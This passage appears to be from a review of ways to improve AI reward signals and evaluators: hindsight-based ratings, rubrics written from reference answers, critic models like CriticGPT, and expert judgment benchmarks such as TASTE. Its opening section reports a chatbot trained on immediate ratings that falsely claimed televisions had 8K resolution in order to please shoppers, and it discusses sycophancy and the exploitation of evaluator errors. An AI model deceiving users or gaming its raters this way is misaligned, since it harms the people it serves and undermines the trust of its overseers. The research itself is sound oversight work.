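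True utility is what the shopper really gained, on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training on immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, whereas the chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

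The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
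| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that misled its users and one that helped them.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the rater too optimistic, but the world model isn't given the chatbot's claims when it produces the outcome. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still won't have it. The chatbot could still exploit other errors. For instance, if the world model overrated one brand, the chatbot could get higher ratings by steering shoppers towards it.

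A language model produced the hindsight ratings used in training, and people only tested the result. Checking a television's resolution is much easier than predicting how a friend will respond to an apology, and Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations. Training on hindsight about shopping also did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On a separate sycophancy test, the chatbot trained this way adopted users' preferences 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after training on immediate ratings.

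### Rubrics written from reference answers

An evaluator can also judge badly because its criteria are incomplete or wrong. A language model that writes a medical rubric from the question alone can include only what it knows or guesses. Giving it a good reference answer should lead to fewer missing or mistaken criteria.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues in which a policy trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for one trained on rubrics written without them. Another study in the survey suggests that wrong criteria do more harm than missing ones. Incomplete rubrics lowered the policy's score gradually, while rubrics that reversed the criteria cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

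Reference answers also help evaluators grade. Without them, one verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, presumably because strong models' mistakes look more plausible.

A better rubric still needs a judge that can apply it. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. A reference answer also doesn't ensure that the rubric penalises padding or false claims.

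Test accuracy is only a rough guide to choosing that judge. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a judge that worked through a checklist produced better policies than specialised reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

### Help from a critic

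A developer can keep the same rater and add a critic that points out possible flaws in the output being rated. The critique is meant to improve the rating and is never shown to the policy.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. To train it, people inserted bugs into model-written code and described them, so the critic had known flaws to find. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

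A critic can be useful even if half its objections are false. Suppose one answer in five is flawed, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. Among 100 answers, it raises 16 justified objections and 16 false ones. If the rater accepts them all, J (1 minus the two error rates) is 0.6. An unaided rater who passes half the flawed answers and rejects 5% of the sound ones has a J of only 0.45.

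This comparison assumes that errors are random. If the critic's false objections are concentrated on an unusual but correct coding style, training may eliminate that style. If the critic has the same blind spots as the policy, it will miss the flaws the rater most needs to know about, and a rater who trusts it may check less carefully than before.

### Judging research proposals

Raters can also act as critics for each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried this on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task on which even experts disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

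Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion didn't raise this overall figure, which was 49% afterwards. But among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by making confidence a better guide to which judgments other experts would share. If a reward model were trained on every expert's first impression, most of its data would be noise.

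Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. They kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models are unreliable.

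The labels are uncertain too. If two researchers are each right 87% of the time and err independently, they agree about 77% of the time. A perfect judge would match either researcher's labels only 87% of the time. Fashionable views or blind spots that the researchers share would increase their agreement without making them more accurate.

Some of the models' mistakes have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which researchers were not supposed to focus on under the rubric. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Examples of experts' preferences helped some models, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as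 which techniques a particular researcher liked.

More time might help both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but the other models tested didn't improve consistently.

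Models do much better when experiments can settle who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the compute. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so this doesn't show that the models were right in TASTE when they disagreed with the researchers. Carrying out both proposals in a pair would be a fairer test, but some safety research tries to forecast the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, so its results can't be checked in time to train a judge.
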